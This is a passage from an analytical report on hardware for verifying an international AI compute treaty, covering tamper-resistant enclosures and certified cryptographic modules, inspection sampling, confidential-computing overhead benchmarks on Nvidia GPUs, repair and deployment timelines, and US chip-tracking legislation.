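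A detonator placed on top of the heatsink did nothing useful, but one placed in a hole drilled through the heatsink pulverized the chip. The second arrangement is the closest to a usable product, but the results list only one trial of it, so the talk's claim that a well-placed detonator reliably destroys GPUs is premature. The team also set off the charges by fuse or electrical circuit, so the experiments did not test whether a tamper sensor would trigger them in time. Permits and a safe container for the blast still have to be worked out.

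False alarms are a more serious obstacle to any destructive response. If each server in a fleet had one false alarm every ten years, such a response would destroy about a tenth of the fleet every year. Ten days without a false alarm in one Dell server is far too little evidence of the reliability that a treaty would need. A false alarm that only erased keys would do less harm, because inspectors could examine the machine and give it new ones.

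### The certified modules

The main public standard for such devices is FIPS 140, which the US government uses to validate cryptographic hardware. ICMC, a conference on these modules, summarizes the physical requirements of the standard's four levels. Level 2 requires evidence of tampering, such as seals. Level 3 adds a strong enclosure or hard coating. At level 4, an envelope around the module must detect penetration and erase the secrets, and the module must also cope with abnormal temperatures and voltages. Staat and colleagues compare Amazon's level 3 module, which has a metal case with a switch under a removable cover, with IBM's level 4 cards, which have a full mesh.

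In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four level 4 devices on sale, from IBM and a company called Private Machines. One is the IBM 4770, a plug-in card covered by NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023). Private Machines' product is a standalone unit, and sec-certs' *ENFORCER R1* (2021) lists data center integration among its intended uses. These devices were validated under FIPS 140-2, and NIST scheduled all remaining FIPS 140-2 validations to move to a historical list on September 21, 2026. The move was part of the change to FIPS 140-3 and does not imply that anyone found a flaw. According to sec-certs, a successor to the ENFORCER was awaiting review under FIPS 140-3 in September 2025.

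Petrie and Aarne know of no publicly known break of any of the four devices, but they think a state could probably compromise even the best current enclosures. The cost per device, which matters most for a covert violator, is unknown. Staat and colleagues cite researchers who used needles to get past the tamper protection of two other devices, both payment terminals.

Manufacturers also keep their designs secret, partly because physical protection is easier to attack than cryptography. This secrecy would be harder to maintain under a treaty, because rival states would want to study the enclosure before trusting it, and would then know exactly what their own engineers had to defeat. The NIST program tests modules for American purposes, so a Chinese verifier would presumably want to repeat the tests.

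### The break of the IBM 4758

Petrie and Aarne mention in a footnote that someone broke an older IBM coprocessor. The best-known attack of this kind was on the 4758, the first device to pass evaluation at level 4, and it did not go through the enclosure.

Richard Clayton and Mike Bond, of the University of Cambridge, attacked the banking software that IBM supplied with the card. They sent it permitted commands in an unexpected combination, which made it export its encryption keys in a form they could crack. According to their university web page, the attack required about 20 minutes of access, one employee's permission to combine parts of keys, a $995 circuit board and two days of computing. Their later paper, *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys*, describes collecting the data in a single ten-minute session.

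The level 4 validation covered the hardware and firmware. The operating system was validated to level 3, and the banking software was not validated. Clayton and Bond therefore say on the University of Cambridge site that they did not break the validation, but question its value to a bank if it excludes the commands the bank uses. IBM released a fix in February 2002. Arnold (2002), replying for IBM on a security mailing list, said there were no reported attacks of this kind on a 4758.

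The case is evidence that the enclosure works, since the researchers found it easier to go around than to break through. It is less reassuring for a guarantee module, which would also have to accept commands from an owner who has a reason to abuse them. An intruder who extracted keys through the command interface would leave the mesh intact, so inspectors would find nothing wrong with the seal.

### Getting a kilowatt through the wall

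The 4758 could sit inside plastic because a card in an ordinary PCI slot uses at most about 25 watts, but Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts.

Petrie and Aarne describe two arrangements. The protective layer can go between the chip and its cooling plate, or the enclosure can contain both. A layer under the plate has to be very thin and conduct heat well. The temperature difference across it is

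Δ*T* = *P* × *t* / (*k* × *A*),

where *P* is the heat flow, *t* the thickness, *k* the material's thermal conductivity and *A* the area. Suppose 1,200 watts pass through 16 square centimeters, about twice the area of an H100 die. A plastic film 0.1 millimeters thick, with a typical conductivity of 0.2 watts per meter per degree, would add 375°C, which rules it out. A filled material with a conductivity of 5 would add 15°C. That might be tolerable, but the layer would also need working sensors.

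Putting the cooling plate inside the enclosure avoids this problem, but the heat still has to get out. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path for a probe, and using radio to detect changes in the foam. Liquid cooling needs much smaller openings, because about 1.7 liters of water per minute can carry away 1,200 watts if the water warms by 10°C. The pipes could cross the wall through a similar barrier, or the coolant could circulate in a sealed loop and pass its heat to outside water through a heat exchanger at the wall, so that no liquid crosses the boundary.

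Sealed enclosures for modern AI servers are still proposals. TamperSec has recruited engineers to design sensor layers and conductive traces for its enclosures, but no independent test of these or any other such enclosure appears to be public.

### Chip, board, tray or rack

The enclosure's boundary determines how much heat has to cross the wall and how much an attacker gains by breaking in once. The table uses the layout of Nvidia's NVL72 and counts only the GPUs' heat.

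| Boundary | GPUs exposed by one breach | Heat crossing the wall | Enclosures for about 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | 1.2 kW | 100,000 |
| Board | 2 | 2.4 kW | 50,000 |
| Tray | 4 | 4.8 kW | 25,000 |
| Rack | 72 | 86 kW | 1,389 |

Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be quicker to design because they don't have to fit closely around a particular accelerator. A sealed rack enclosure could follow standard dimensions, but it would have more surface to protect and would need spare capacity to cope with failed parts.

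A smaller boundary leaves more cables outside, so the links between enclosures need encryption. VentureBeat reported that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every link among its GPUs and CPUs. That makes a boundary around each tray or board more practical than on older systems, if the verifier is willing to rely on Nvidia's encryption.

### How many modules to inspect

Shavit's sampling formula also applies to sealed modules. Assuming inspectors always recognize an altered module, if 1 percent of modules are altered, about 300 random inspections give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If 0.1 percent are altered, the same chance requires about 3,000 inspections. The size of the fleet hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

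Inspectors will miss some tampering. If a share *p* of modules is altered and inspectors recognize an altered one with probability *d*, then *n* inspections find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ. The table gives the number of inspections needed for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

| Chance of recognizing an altered module | 1% of modules altered | 0.1% of modules altered |
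|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 2,995 |
| 50% | 598 | 5,990 |
| 10% | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| 1% | 29,956 | 299,572 |

An inspection that works half the time is therefore still useful, because inspectors can double the sample. At 1 percent, the program becomes impractical.

This assumes that each inspection succeeds or fails independently, which is optimistic. A state that learned to forge a seal perfectly would use the same method on every module. If the chance that it has such a method is 50 percent, the chance of detection can't exceed 50 percent, even if inspectors examine the whole fleet. Using several kinds of seal and sensor would help more than a larger sample, since the state would have to defeat them all.

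Inspectors can also raise false alarms. Suppose 1 percent of modules are altered, and inspectors flag half of those along with 1 percent of the unaltered ones. Only about a third of the flagged modules would then be altered. The treaty would need to require a more thorough second examination, perhaps in a shared laboratory, before anyone made an accusation.

Larger enclosures reduce the number of inspections less than one might expect from the table of boundaries. In Shavit's example, a forbidden run uses 314 H100s for a year. If each of 100,000 chips had its own enclosure, about 950 inspections would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 314. With 72 chips per enclosure, there would be 1,389 enclosures. The prover would need to open only five, so inspectors would have to examine 626 enclosures for the same chance of finding one that had been opened.

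### Whether on-die blocks need an enclosure too

An on-die security block already has some protection, because changing its circuits requires tools such as a focused ion beam, but it depends on parts outside the chip. Researchers took over AMD's on-die security processor by disturbing its power supply, and obtained Intel's keys from the memory connection. A sealed board or server would make both attacks harder. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* likewise treats strong anti-tamper protection, possibly against states, as essential for on-chip licensing.

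For on-die logic, Petrie and Aarne suggest a chip-scale enclosure, which manufacturers could add early in the supply chain, with a larger one around it. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which is meant to protect valuable models from theft, also combines the two approaches, calling for accelerators that protect a model even under physical attack and for shielded racks around them.

If on-die blocks also need enclosures, they lose much of their apparent simplicity and would face the same problems with heat, false alarms and inspection as separate modules. A separate module would still be harder for an enclosure to protect, because an intruder could disconnect it more easily than an on-die block.

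An on-die block might therefore need only a tamper-evident enclosure with regular inspections where a module would need an enclosure that disables the accelerator. This advantage disappears if the vendor helps the prover.

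## Measurements of speed, power and maintenance

Sealing an accelerator makes it harder to repair, and encrypting its data can slow it down. Several groups have measured the slowdown from on-die security by running the same workload on Nvidia GPUs with confidential computing on and off. Only estimates exist for guarantee modules, because nobody has published a test of one on an accelerator's data path.

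### Benchmarks of confidential computing

The earliest tests covered inference on one Hopper GPU. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, ran three language models and found that larger models lost less speed. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured bigger losses on a rented cloud machine. They reported gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 percent of the slower, confidential speed, which equal losses of 15 and 17 percent of normal speed.

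Four sets of results cover Blackwell. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tests up to eight B200s in one server. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) mostly uses a single B300. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) compares eight B300s with eight of the older H200s. Nvidia's own *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* advertises up to 98 percent of normal performance.

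The table converts all the results to the share of normal throughput that confidential mode cost. "Tuned" software includes changes made for confidential mode.

| Workload | GPUs | Measured by | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, three models | 1 H100 or H200 | Zhu and colleagues | 0–9% |
| Inference, two models | 1 H100 | Wang and colleagues | 15–17% |
| Inference, several models | 1 B300 | Yin and Wang | 1–28% |
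| Inference, tuned, long answers | 4 or 8 B200s | Asad and Grunseid | 1.5–3% |
| Inference, tuned | B300s, number not stated | Nvidia | 1–7.5% |
| Inference, untuned | 8 B300s | Verma and Drean | 30–48% |
| Training, three configurations | 8 B200s | Asad and Grunseid | 10–19% |
| Full fine-tuning | 8 H200s | Verma and Drean | 18% |
| Full fine-tuning | 8 B300s | Verma and Drean | 21% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 8 H200s | Verma and Drean | 32% |
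| LoRA fine-tuning | 8 B300s | Verma and Drean | 30% |

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, and LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. LoRA does less arithmetic per step than full fine-tuning but needs much of the same coordination, so the fixed overhead takes a larger share of its time.

Most of these figures come from companies with a commercial interest in confidential computing, and many come from a single run. The small losses reported for tuned inference are still fairly credible, because the same companies also published the large losses for untuned software. The differences within each study are also larger than the noise. On eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid found a loss of 14 percent when the model wrote answers of 256 tokens (word fragments), but only 1 to 4 percent with 2,048 tokens.

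The training results are the most important for a treaty and also the worst. In the simplest B200 test, a 41-billion-parameter model took 15.8 seconds per step instead of 13.95, a throughput loss of about 12 percent. Switching to eight-bit numbers, which speeds up the arithmetic but not the communication, raised the loss to 19 percent.

For Rubin, Nvidia promises performance comparable to unencrypted operation but gives no measurements with the claim. No independent benchmark appears to be public.

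### Where the time goes

Confidential mode barely affects the speed of the GPU's arithmetic. In Yin and Wang's test, a chain of 96,000 matrix multiplications on a B300 took 7.04 seconds in confidential mode and 7.03 seconds without it. The data was already in HBM, which confidential mode does not encrypt.

The slowdown in confidential mode comes from moving data between the CPU and the GPU. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's memory directly, so the CPU encrypts the data and passes it through a shared staging area. Yin and Wang found that this cut the transfer rate to the GPU from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second. Weights that stay on the GPU are transferred only once, but commands and small pieces of data are transferred constantly.

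Asad and Grunseid measured the cost of a single command. Telling a B200 to start a kernel took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, an increase of about 12. One common serving program, vLLM, issues about 185 commands for each round of tokens. That should add

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds,

and the measured increase was 2.28, on a step that normally took 4.51. The remedy is to record a sequence of commands once and replay it with a single command. In a synthetic test, this reduced the slowdown from 141 percent to 4 percent.

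Yin and Wang trace the problem to a different operation. In their slowest well-controlled test, 1,138 small copies to the GPU accounted for nearly all of the delay, because each took 1.4 milliseconds instead of 0.03. The two teams used different models and software versions, so both explanations may be correct. In either case, the encryption itself takes very little time. Asad and Grunseid found it used only 0.5 percent of CPU time while a model was generating text.

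A third delay comes from reading each new token back from the GPU. Normally the CPU prepares the next step while this copy runs, but in confidential mode it has to wait. On one B200, an untuned server lost 34 to 39 percent of its throughput to this delay. After Asad and Grunseid moved the waiting to a separate thread and made other changes, the loss on a different model was generally about 1 percent.

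Software can do less about traffic between GPUs, which probably explains the training results. Training repeatedly combines partial results from all the GPUs, and on four B200s encryption slowed this operation by about 16 percent, from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second. Short messages took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. Verma and Drean found a similar delay on Hopper, which doesn't encrypt NVLink, so most of the delay must have another cause. They suspect extra bookkeeping in Nvidia's closed firmware. Blackwell's confidential mode also prevents the NVLink switches from adding up results in transit, so the GPUs have to do it.

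The relative loss can be larger on faster accelerators. Yin and Wang report that the same software lost about 10 percent on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26 percent on the much faster B300. The B300 finished its arithmetic sooner, but the crossings took about as long on both chips.

### From one server to thousands

All the benchmarks with a stated number of GPUs used eight or fewer, while a leading training run uses thousands. Asad and Grunseid point out that confidential mode keeps NICs from reading the GPU's memory, so data bound for another server must go from the GPU to its CPU, then to the other server's CPU, and then to the GPU there.

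The eight-GPU tests did not measure this route, but its first stage runs at about 10 gigabytes per second per GPU, while a modern NIC can carry about 100. A training run that needed the full speed of its network could therefore slow down much more than those tests suggest. A new standard called TDISP would let the GPU and NIC exchange protected data directly, but the hardware and drivers tested did not yet support it.

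The benchmarks also measure the overhead of keeping data secret, which differs somewhat from the overhead of verifying a treaty. An on-die block that only counted operations and signed the total would not have to encrypt anything, and might add very little overhead. Nobody has published a measurement of such a block on a commercial accelerator.

### Power

Confidential mode does not increase the GPU's power draw. On an untuned server, Asad and Grunseid measured 543 watts in confidential mode and 687 watts without it. The GPU drew less power because it spent more time waiting, but it also produced fewer tokens. Dividing power by throughput gives 0.080 joules per token in confidential mode and 0.062 without it, so confidential mode used 29 percent more energy per token. In a test where throughput fell by less than 2 percent, the energy per token hardly changed.

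These readings are for the GPU and omit the CPU's work on encryption. The closest thing to a power figure for a guarantee module is Petrie and Aarne's estimate of how much arithmetic its encryption would require.

### The encryption estimate for a module

Petrie and Aarne assume that a module would use AES-GCM, a standard method that both hides data and reveals changes to it. With a 256-bit key, AES puts each block of data through 14 rounds of about four operations, which they round to 50 operations per byte. They add half as much again for authentication, for a total of 75. An H100 performs 1.98 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second, so encrypting a link of bandwidth *B* bytes per second would take a share of

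*B* × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

of an H100's computing power. They use the same share as a rough guide to energy and board space.

| Link on an H100 | Bandwidth | Operations per second | Share of an H100 | Equivalent in 800-gigabit NICs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 9.6 × 10¹² | 0.5% | 1.3 |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 6.75 × 10¹³ | 3.4% | 9 |
| HBM | 3,000 GB/s | 2.25 × 10¹⁴ | 11.4% | 30 |

The paper's formula for PCIe mistakenly uses the HBM bandwidth, but its answer of 0.5 percent is consistent with the correct PCIe bandwidth of 128 gigabytes per second.

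The last column shows how many NICs of the kind Petrie and Aarne favor would be needed to carry the same traffic. Each of these NICs moves 100 gigabytes per second and already has encryption circuits, so an interlock in the same position could probably encrypt its traffic at full speed. Guarding an H100's NVLink ports would take nine times that capacity.

Dedicated circuits also need not add much delay. AES-GCM can prepare its random-looking stream of bits before the data arrives, then combine the two in one quick operation. The authentication code can follow separately. Circuits in Graphcore's experimental accelerator encrypted PCIe traffic at the link's full speed of 32 gigabytes per second. Vaswani and colleagues measured a training overhead below 5 percent, although the prototype did not encrypt the links between accelerators.

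Using the accelerator's ordinary circuits would be a mistake. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) had no access to Nvidia drivers for confidential training on several GPUs, so in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* they emulated the encryption with programs running on the GPUs. On four GPUs, a training step took 8.68 times as long on average. On eight B200s, which have built-in support for encrypted NVLink, steps took only 11 to 24 percent longer. The emulation is therefore a poor guide to the speed of Nvidia's hardware, but it shows that an encryption workload can take far more time than its share of operations suggests, because part of the authentication has to happen in sequence and GPUs are built for parallel work.

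The requirements are also growing quickly. VentureBeat lists 3.6 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth and about 22 terabytes per second of HBM bandwidth for each Rubin GPU. By the same formula, encrypting the NVLink traffic would take 14 percent of an H100's computing power, and encrypting the HBM traffic would take 83 percent. These shares would be smaller on a Rubin GPU, which is much faster than an H100, but a separate module would need its own encryption circuits.

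A module only has to encrypt the links that leave its enclosure. For a server tray, these are NVLink and PCIe, with a total overhead of 3.9 percent based on the H100 figures. For a rack, only PCIe has to be encrypted, with an overhead of 0.5 percent. Larger enclosures therefore have less encryption overhead, but they cost more to maintain.

### Repairing a sealed unit

Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3 implies about one unexpected interruption for every 50,000 GPU-hours. A rack of 72 GPUs would reach that total in

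50,000 / 72 ≈ 694 hours,

or 29 days. A tray of four GPUs would take 12,500 hours, about 17 months.

Some interruptions come from software, and a restart often clears a hardware error, so not every interruption requires a repair. The share that would require opening the enclosure is uncertain, so the table gives results for two assumed shares. In both cases, each opening is assumed to take the whole enclosure out of service for two days while technicians repair and reseal it under inspection.

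| GPUs in the enclosure | Time between interruptions | Capacity lost if every interruption requires opening | Capacity lost if one in ten does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 (rack) | 29 days | 6.9% | 0.7% |
| 4 (tray) | 17 months | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| 1 (chip) | 5.7 years | 0.1% | 0.01% |

The Llama 3 training run used H100s, and denser, liquid-cooled racks may fail more or less often. Sealing could also change the failure rate by making the parts run hotter or preventing routine maintenance.

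The number of openings depends on the number of failures, not on the size of the enclosure. A fleet of 100,000 GPUs would have about 48 interruptions a day. If one in ten required a repair, inspectors would have to supervise about five openings a day, or 1,750 a year. Each repair would also give the prover a legitimate reason to have the enclosure open. Petrie and Aarne would prefer never to reopen an enclosure, for security reasons.

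They suggest including spare accelerators instead, so that a sealed unit can keep working after a few failures. Over four years, a 72-GPU rack would have about 50 interruptions at the Llama 3 rate. If one in ten permanently disabled a GPU, the rack would lose about five. Because failures are random, it would need nine spares, an eighth of the rack, for a 95 percent chance of lasting the full four years. Owners could use the spares in the meantime, so the average loss of capacity would be smaller.

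Spare GPUs do not help if a cooling pipe, power supply or NVLink switch fails. Spares also suit some designs better than others. In an NVL72, all the GPUs connect through central switches, so the rest can work around a missing one. Petrie and Aarne note that Google instead links its TPUs in a grid, where a single failed device disrupts the routes between others.

### What owners might accept

Petrie and Aarne give rough limits on added cost of 1 to 2 percent in ordinary use, 5 percent under regulation, and 20 percent with strong political support. Comparing the benchmarks with these limits requires converting lost throughput into extra hardware. An owner who loses a share *s* of throughput needs 1/(1 − *s*) times as many accelerators to do the same work, so a loss of 21 percent means buying 27 percent more accelerators.

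| Case | Kind of evidence | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| On-die confidential mode, tuned inference on B200s | Measured | 1.5–3% |
| On-die confidential mode, training on B200s | Measured | 11–24% |
| On-die confidential mode, full fine-tuning on B300s | Measured | 27% |
| Module around a tray: encryption and repairs | Estimated | about 4–5% |
| Module around a rack: encryption and repairs | Estimated | about 1–8% |

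The overhead of confidential inference is already close to what owners might accept in ordinary use, if they tune their software. Confidential training would need strong political support, and its overhead could exceed even the 20 percent limit. An agreement that required confidential mode for all large training runs would therefore impose a large overhead on present hardware, even before adding the accounting that a treaty needs.

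The module estimates look better, but they leave out the cost of the guarantee processor, the enclosure, the spare accelerators and the inspectors. They also count encryption operations but not the fixed delay on each message, which caused much of the loss in Nvidia's system. With a tray-sized module, encryption and repairs alone would use up most of the 5 percent limit. A rack-sized module could leave more room, but only if few failures required opening it.

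## Forecasts and expert ratings: retrofitting and time to coverage

Even if owners accepted these costs, a treaty would still need the hardware to reach most of the world's accelerators, which would take years. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne estimated the number of years and set a target of large-scale deployment by 2027.

### The 2025 timing model

Petrie and Aarne estimate that logic built into the accelerator die or its circuit board would reach coverage 3.7 to 7.9 years after vendors begin serious work. They expect vendors to take 1 to 4 years to change all the leading designs, and older chips to stay useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation launches. The second range is based on data from the research institute Epoch AI.

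Nvidia doesn't publish its design schedules, so the 1-to-4-year range is a rough guess. It fits reports that a major change takes about three years from design to rollout. The other range depends on how fast the stock of chips grows. Epoch AI had found that the computing power of installed Nvidia chips was doubling every 10 months. If all the old chips stay in use and every added chip is from the new generation, the old chips' share of computing power after *n* doublings is 1/2ⁿ. That gives about 11 percent after 2.7 years and 4 percent after 3.9 years.

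With a doubling time of 20 months, the old chips would take 5.4 to 7.8 years to fall to the same shares, for a total of 6.4 to 11.8 years. A treaty that limited AI development could itself cause such a slowdown, because companies would have less reason to buy accelerators.

For firmware changes or retrofitted parts, Petrie and Aarne estimate 2 to 4 years if integration is straightforward. If it isn't, everyone has to wait for the vendors. For on-chip mechanisms, Ansari cites the 2024 CNAS report's estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development, then 4 years for wide enough deployment. That is close to Petrie and Aarne's upper figure, but Onni Aarne co-wrote both reports, so the agreement adds little confidence.

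| Route | Development | Spread through the fleet | Total | If work began in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated hardware, 2025 estimate | 1–4 years | 2.7–3.9 years | 3.7–7.9 years | Mid-2030 to late 2034 |
| On-chip mechanisms, 2024 estimate | 1.5–4 years | 4 years | 5.5–8 years | Mid-2032 to late 2034 |
| Firmware or retrofitted parts, if integration is easy | Not separated | Not separated | 2–4 years | Late 2028 to late 2030 |

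The comparison probably makes retrofitting look too fast relative to built-in hardware. The figures for built-in hardware include the time for new chips to replace old ones, while the 2-to-4-year range may not include the time needed to fit a device to every accelerator.

### The 2027 target in December 2026

Petrie and Aarne chose 2027 as their target because companies were planning enormous data centers for 2025 to 2030 and might keep using the same hardware and buildings long after that. Guarantee modules are very unlikely to meet this target. The most optimistic estimate for a retrofit was two years from April 2025, and it required someone to start a large project immediately. The published prototypes still only measure power from outside.

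The engineering effort looks fairly small. Petrie and Aarne expected a tamper-evident enclosure to take 2 to 10 person-years and to be usable within one to three years. Adding their estimates for the processor, the compute-graph system and the automated checks gives roughly 40 to 90 person-years, not counting integration. A company the size of Nvidia could staff this without much trouble. The larger obstacles are access to the accelerators, manufacturing time, and whether data-center owners will install the result.

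On-die security blocks are in a better position than separate sealed modules because millions of accelerators may already have one, but these blocks don't keep the usage records that a treaty needs. During 2027, the parties could realistically have new software or firmware for some existing blocks, along with seals, cameras and inspections.

### What the installed stock implies

Retrofitting existing AI chips would be a very large project. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If all of these sat in trays of four, a retrofit would need about five million enclosures, or nearly 3,500 installations a day for four years. With 72 chips per enclosure, it would need about 190 installations a day over the same period. Many of the chips are in other kinds of server, so installers would also need several enclosure designs.

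They would also have to find the chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. It has identified the facilities for only 15 percent of the total. Sales records can also be wrong about where a chip is now. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive told a Senate committee on December 3 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips.

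Even a small part of this remainder could matter. One percent of 4.5 million chips is 45,000, and that many H100s could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations in a year at the rate in Shavit's example. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find facilities above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At the same rate, 10,000 H100s could still perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year.

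These figures point to a weakness in the timing model. Old chips become unimportant for frontier development when newer chips vastly outnumber and outperform them, but they could still matter under a treaty. A treaty might prohibit any training run above a fixed number of operations, and an H100 will perform as many operations per second in 2032 as it did in 2023. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect that developers may need less computing power for dangerous capabilities over time. Under a fixed or falling limit, old chips would stay relevant until they wore out or their owners scrapped them or had them fitted with a module. Waiting 2.7 to 3.9 years would not be enough, which strengthens the case for retrofitting.

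Epoch AI's total shows that chips with built-in logic would have to replace many millions of existing chips. Testing the 2.7-to-3.9-year range would require a count by chip generation, which the total doesn't provide.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe a fallback that needs neither separate modules nor on-die security blocks. Where inspectors can't verify what the chips are doing, the operator switches them off and the inspectors continuously check that they stay off. This could start as soon as the parties had inspectors in place, but states would give up the use of expensive hardware until the modules or new accelerators arrived.

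### How reviewers rate the two placements

Several reviews rate built-in and attached devices, mostly on their writers' own judgment. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues drew on existing literature, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis. They think built-in features offer the most transparency and could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but have severe security problems, including untrusted suppliers. They consider attached devices the best way to make existing hardware verifiable, and count guarantee modules among the devices that monitor network traffic. The strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chip.

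Ansari reviewed the literature and rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale of technical readiness, using the more cautious assessment where sources disagreed. On-chip metering (counting operations in hardware) received "requires R&D", the second-lowest rating, which is for technically plausible ideas with no working prototype. Ansari groups embedded security blocks, guarantee processors in an enclosure, and adapted performance counters in this one category, so readers can't tell from the rating which placement is closer to use. For domestic regulation, Ansari suggests using adapted counters on all existing hardware where owners cooperate, and guarantee processors where states need higher assurance.

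Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements. Four include both on-chip and off-chip verification. One of these four, a 2025 report by Harack and colleagues, also includes firmware licensing and limits on the bandwidth between chips. None of the eight includes only one of the two placements, which is informative even though inclusion in a proposal isn't a rating of how well a mechanism works.

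| Review | What the judgment rests on | Built-in features | Attached devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Literature, 18 interviews, own analysis | Most transparent, but insecure chips may need replacing | Can fit existing chips, but the technology is unfinished |
| Ansari | Literature and a readiness scale | Metering requires R&D, and existing counters are the cheapest and weakest option | Same readiness rating, with higher assurance but a single point of failure |
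| Harack and colleagues, as listed by Koopmanschap and Barten | Inclusion in a proposal | Included | Included |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Comparison of proposals and analysis of technical feasibility | One layer among several | Might verify chips without built-in security |

The reviews disagree most about what the parties could rely on today. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around both kinds of device until research makes substantial progress. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about chips in known facilities, because inspectors could combine both kinds of device with cameras and reruns of declared work, and could shut down a facility as a last resort. Their confidence depends on putting every chip in a monitored facility and initially giving inspectors continuous physical access. They don't assess whether states would agree to these conditions.

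The two sources disagree less about readiness than their wording suggests. The built-in features that Baker and colleagues call commonplace are functions like secure boot and confidential computing. Ansari's low rating is for counting operations, which those functions don't do.

The reviews also share many sources. All of them use designs by Petrie and various colleagues, and two of the eight proposals have the same lead author. The reviews' agreement that both placements are worth developing is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups would be.

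The lists of unfinished work in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* may be more useful to an outside group than the ratings. For built-in features, the list includes open designs for secure boot and confidential computing, a way to check that a scanned chip matches its design, and leading vendors adopting the designs. Outsiders can work on all of these except adoption. For attached devices, they could in principle also build the network taps, sensors, enclosures and small trusted clusters for checking the results.

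### Legislation that could speed up on-die features

American lawmakers may push vendors to act sooner, for reasons unrelated to a treaty. A bipartisan group introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop chip smuggling to China. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), the bill would require AI chip makers to build location verification into their chips before exporting them.

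By November 2026, the act was one of three chip measures being considered for the annual defense bill. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported that lawmakers thought the measures' chances had improved. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported the Senate Banking Committee chair's support on December 3. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) described this as the last approval the measures needed to join the bill. As of December 4, congressional leaders had not released the bill's final text, and the act was not law.

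The act may not lead to any new silicon. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), allows software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms, and periodic inspections would count. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement, using techniques that were already feasible when the act became law. Petrie and Aarne expect new designs to take one to four years, so vendors would most likely comply with software for existing chips or with audits.

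Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, wanted rules to stop chips without a valid export license from starting up. But CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft of the Chip Security Act that did not require a kill switch and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. The draft also left telemetry and performance limits to a later feasibility study. A treaty verifier would need telemetry most, because a chip's location does not show what work it is doing.

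The act would also leave out chips that a treaty between the United States and China would need to cover. It applies to chips sent abroad, so American data centers would be exempt. One of its companion bills would ban the sale of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months, so the newest tracked chips would mainly be outside both countries.

*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's opposition to the three measures in July. Adding tracking technology under an American export law would probably make Chinese officials trust on-die blocks even less, regardless of its effect on the blocks' technical quality.

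### Nvidia's objections and the replies

Nvidia has publicly opposed kill switches and backdoors in its chips, arguing that hackers and hostile states could exploit them. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Supporters dispute that. Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) points out that developers have demonstrated location checks on H100s, based on how long a chip takes to reply. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could implement the safeguards, but he had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

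Nvidia has since moved closer to the lawmakers' position. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, so that they could verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. A year earlier, Nvidia had stressed that the software was optional.

The change shows how quickly a vendor can introduce a requirement when it controls supply and the hardware already exists. Coverage is still small. Nvidia reports that the service covers over 100,000 data-center GPUs, and 100,000 is about 0.5 percent of Epoch AI's worldwide total.

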